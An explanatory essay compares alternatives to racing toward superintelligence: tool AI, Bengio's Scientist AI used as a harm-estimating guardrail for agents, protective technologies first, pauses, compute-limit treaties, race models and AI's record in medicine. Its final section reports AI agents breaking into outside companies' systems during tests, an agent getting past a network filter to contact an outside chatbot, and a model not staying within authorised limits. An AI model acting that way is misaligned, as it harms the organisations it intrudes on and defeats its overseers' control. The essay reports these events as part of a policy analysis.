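In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once. A system can have some of these properties without having all three. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else, and a bidding program in an online auction acts by itself but isn't very clever. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management.

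"Engineering the future", the chapter on alternatives in Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes giving biologists and chemists better tools instead of building "a million digital geniuses" to replace them. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would then take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but he doesn't estimate the delay. He still prefers to wait because a rushed superintelligence could kill everyone, and almost everyone could still benefit from a safe one that arrived later.

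Tools have dangers of their own. They could help someone make a chemical weapon, run convincing scams or manipulate people, and they would probably still put many people out of work. Asked whether society can manage all this, Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe". But people could recover from most of these harms, unlike extinction.

It may be hard to keep AI tools from becoming agents, systems that plan and act by themselves. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that companies will turn tools into agents because an agent saves its owner time and can learn from the results of its own actions. A government that allows tools therefore has to keep checking what people connect them to.

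### An AI that explains but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would be highly intelligent but have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A biologist could ask how likely a molecule is to slow a tumour's growth, then use the answers to choose the most informative experiment.

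Today's chatbots learn partly by imitating people and partly by earning rewards, and both methods can teach them to deceive. Bengio and colleagues would instead train Scientist AI towards a fixed target with a single best solution, so that more computing power should bring it closer to the correct probabilities. They also want to stop its predictions from changing events, as a published election forecast might. To avoid this, users could ask it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

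Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance is above a limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 100,000 actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, has nearly a 10% chance of causing one.

Nobody knows how long such a system would take to build. In June 2025, when it was still a research plan, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it. Even if the plan works and Scientist AI has no goals of its own, someone could ask it which action would best achieve their goal and have another program carry out the answer.

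### Protective technologies first

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, suggest that governments and funders change the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies include defences, safety features and safer substitutes, such as low-emission energy sources that replace coal. For AI, this could mean securing the software of hospitals and power grids before AI systems can attack it, or developing ways to control advanced AI before anyone builds it.

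This route keeps the benefits of superintelligence but postpones them until the protections are ready. Some protections would save lives in the meantime. Faster vaccine production, for example, helps against natural epidemics too. The approach works only if people can predict how technologies will affect each other and can change their timing. Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are sometimes possible.

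Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that defences can keep up with attacks. Biological attacks, for example, may remain much cheaper than protection against them, and a superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. This is a strong objection to relying on defences once a superintelligence exists, but it gives little reason not to build them during a delay, when they would protect people from less capable AI.

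### Smarter people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they still seem to want superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that they suggest a team of people genetically engineered for extreme intelligence could help the world reach it safely.

Using genetics to raise human intelligence would probably be the slowest route. Scientists would first have to learn how to engineer more intelligent children, who would then need at least 20 years to grow up and train as researchers. Choosing among ordinary embryos would achieve little. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence would add about 2.5 IQ points compared with the average embryo. Larger gains would require changing many genes at once, which could injure the children. Very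 intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner, since they wouldn't necessarily be more cautious.

### The same systems, more slowly

A simpler proposal is to build the same systems more slowly and use the extra time for safety research. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slowing down could add a year or two for research and testing.

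In Gan's scenario, the last stage of AI development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He considers a company that first spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the company can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. The risk falls to 8%, even if that research is only 69% as productive as Gan mainly assumes.

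On these figures, the delay is clearly worthwhile. About 0.8% of the world's population dies in a year, while the risk of catastrophe falls by 67 percentage points. If the full-speed risk were only 5%, the same policy would cut it to about 0.3%, still a much larger gain than the loss from waiting. But the conclusion depends on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is.

The policy would also leave the company's customers, including doctors and biologists, without its tools for the whole 30 months. Under a milder version, which starts with seven and a half months of safety research, customers would lose about 4% of the value of five years' service. This version works only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

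The safer routes involve very different waits. The table shows how many people would die during each one at today's rate.

| Wait | Example | Deaths | As a share of today's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Gan's slowdown | 62 million | 0.8% |
| 2 years | The longer end of Amodei's estimate | 124 million | 1.5% |
| 25 years | Raising a generation of enhanced researchers | 1.6 billion | 19% |
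| 40 years | A halt lasting several decades | 2.5 billion | 30% |

Aguirre's claim that almost everyone would still benefit is therefore reasonable if the wait is a few years, but not if it is several decades. The table shows the most that people could lose by waiting. The actual loss would be smaller if AI tools saved some of these people, or if a superintelligence needed years to cure them.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

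Some of the best results have come from narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to design two antibiotics that worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and MRSA in mice.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target of the drug rentosertib and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company needed about 18 months to find the molecule, and then more than four years to get results from a 12-week trial, published in 2025. The 18 patients on the highest dose could on average breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, so the benefit could turn out to be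 smaller or absent.

Other results are mixed. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill chemists designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in two large psoriasis trials. But in May that year, Recursion, a company that uses AI to find drugs, had abandoned a treatment for a brain disorder when longer follow-up failed to confirm its early promise. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. Only four of ten had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is too few to show that AI picks better drugs.

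General models have so far contributed mostly ideas. In 2025, a Google system built on its general-purpose Gemini model took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing this and hadn't yet published it, although one of its earlier papers contained part of the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. It is hard to say how much the model added in either case, and neither discovery is a treatment.

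### Are ideas or trials the bottleneck?

Between 2011 and 2020, only about 8% of drugs that entered human trials won approval in the United States, and getting from trials to approval took about ten and a half years on average, according to the industry group BIO. If finding a drug takes another five years, a narrow tool that halved the search would shorten the whole process from 15.5 years to 13. A superintelligence that finished the search in a day would shorten it to 10.5 years, saving only two and a half years more than the tool.

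Choosing better drugs matters more, because only 29% of drugs passed the second phase of trials. If AI doubled that rate, twice as many drugs entering trials would reach patients. Both narrow tools and general systems might do this by predicting more accurately which drugs will work.

Amodei argues that medicine needs general systems. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI as a virtual biologist that chooses questions and runs experiments as well as analysing data. He expects such systems to fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. A program that predicts protein shapes can't decide which part of the ageing process to interfere with, and if people have to make every such decision, they may limit the pace of research. But the systems Amodei describes combine the three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart.

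Sceptics reply that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. Language models improved quickly because they could learn from billions of pages of text and people could judge their answers in seconds. Nobody has comparable data on how human bodies age, and a treatment's effects after 20 years take 20 years to observe. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof without tests on patients. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in a form that a computer can check.

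A superintelligence might speed up experiments by simulating cells, testing drugs on laboratory-grown tissue or studying animals with short lives. A very effective treatment would also be quick to test. If a drug halved a 2% annual risk of death among 70-year-olds, a three-year trial with about 800 people in each group would probably detect the difference. But the trial couldn't show that the benefit lasts for decades, or that the drug doesn't cause cancer after ten years.

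The COVID-19 vaccines went through trials unusually fast, but the trials were still the slow part of development. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and the United States authorised it about 11 months later. Governments could run trials of other drugs faster too, with or without superintelligence.

Bostrom accepts that trials would delay medicines developed by systems just short of superintelligence, and that new treatments take years to reach the whole world. But in his models, the death rate falls as soon as a superintelligence launches successfully. Suppose instead that a superintelligence would deliver greatly extended lives ten years after launch, and that safer tools were certain to deliver the same in 20 years. The faster route would then save ten years of waiting instead of 20, which at today's death rate lowers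 the highest risk worth taking from about 14% to about 7%.

The tools may never defeat ageing. The evidence so far suggests that they can find useful drugs and that trials account for much of the delay. There is little evidence on whether the tools could extend life by centuries.

### How a pause could backfire

Even if a slower route is better, an attempt to follow it could go wrong. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It could move research into secret military projects or to less careful countries, or produce paperwork that slows useful products without making anything safer. Enforcing it might require a dangerously powerful state.

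Some of these failures are unlikely to occur together. A pause too weak to stop anyone won't also become a permanent global ban. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list shows what designers of a pause need to prevent, not that pausing is worse than continuing. He also allows that a failed campaign could do some good, such as by attracting money for safety research.

He thinks the risks depend on who pauses. A company that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work. This needs no new laws and ends when a rival catches up, but the leaders are only a few months ahead. A national ban can last longer but is more likely to push work abroad or into the military. A strictly enforced global ban prevents both, but it has the highest risk of becoming permanent, because people might keep postponing the launch.

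Another danger is that hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden leap when it ends. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, developers would need only about 1/243 as much after five years. A limit on computing power alone would therefore weaken every year.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Under their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, nobody could train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in total, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months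 before a Chinese company caught up.

People could keep using existing AI, and the agreement would make exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. The exceptions would need careful wording to protect medical research. ESM3 and Evo 2, two narrow models that biologists use to study proteins and DNA, each took slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. If the limit applied to them, the agreement would block some of the safer AI it is meant to allow.

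Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They propose starting with smaller steps that build trust, but warn that waiting makes enforcement harder because chips spread and algorithms improve.

### Would rival countries stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) challenges a claim critics of a ban often make, that each country would do better to keep going whatever the others do. It models two rival states that can each race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing avoids that risk. A catastrophe harms both states, whoever causes it.

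The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. The table applies their formulas to two equally advanced states in a winner-take-all race that a small advantage usually decides.

| Harm from a catastrophe, relative to the benefit of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times as large | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times as large | Each pauses only if it expects the other to pause |
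| More than 8.9 times as large | Both pause, whatever they expect |

If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the gains from AI could therefore make a pause easier to maintain.

Even when the leading state is careful, the weaker one may still race. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the weaker state races.

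Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as geopolitical victory is good, so in the model, governments that believed in a 15% risk of extinction would stop racing. Governments that keep racing may think the risk is much lower, or may not act in their citizens' interests. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert warnings as evidence that concern is rising, but public concern doesn't always change what governments do.

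The model also makes pausing look better than it is. In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe, and nobody dies during the wait. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone and probably leave some risk at the end. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as having only two states that each choose once. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

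### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run restarted. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks.

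In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators could make dangers harder to hide, but neither promise limits the speed of progress.

OpenAI stopped again in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

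The summer pauses ended within weeks, so a pause by one company doesn't have to become permanent. The pauses are weaker evidence that a whole industry can keep to a slower pace, because each company stopped on its own terms, and Google presented a new frontier model within a week of OpenAI's September announcement.

OpenAI's September pause was better designed than one that ends on a fixed date, because its end depended on safeguards. But OpenAI would decide for itself when those safeguards were good enough, while its competitors kept working.
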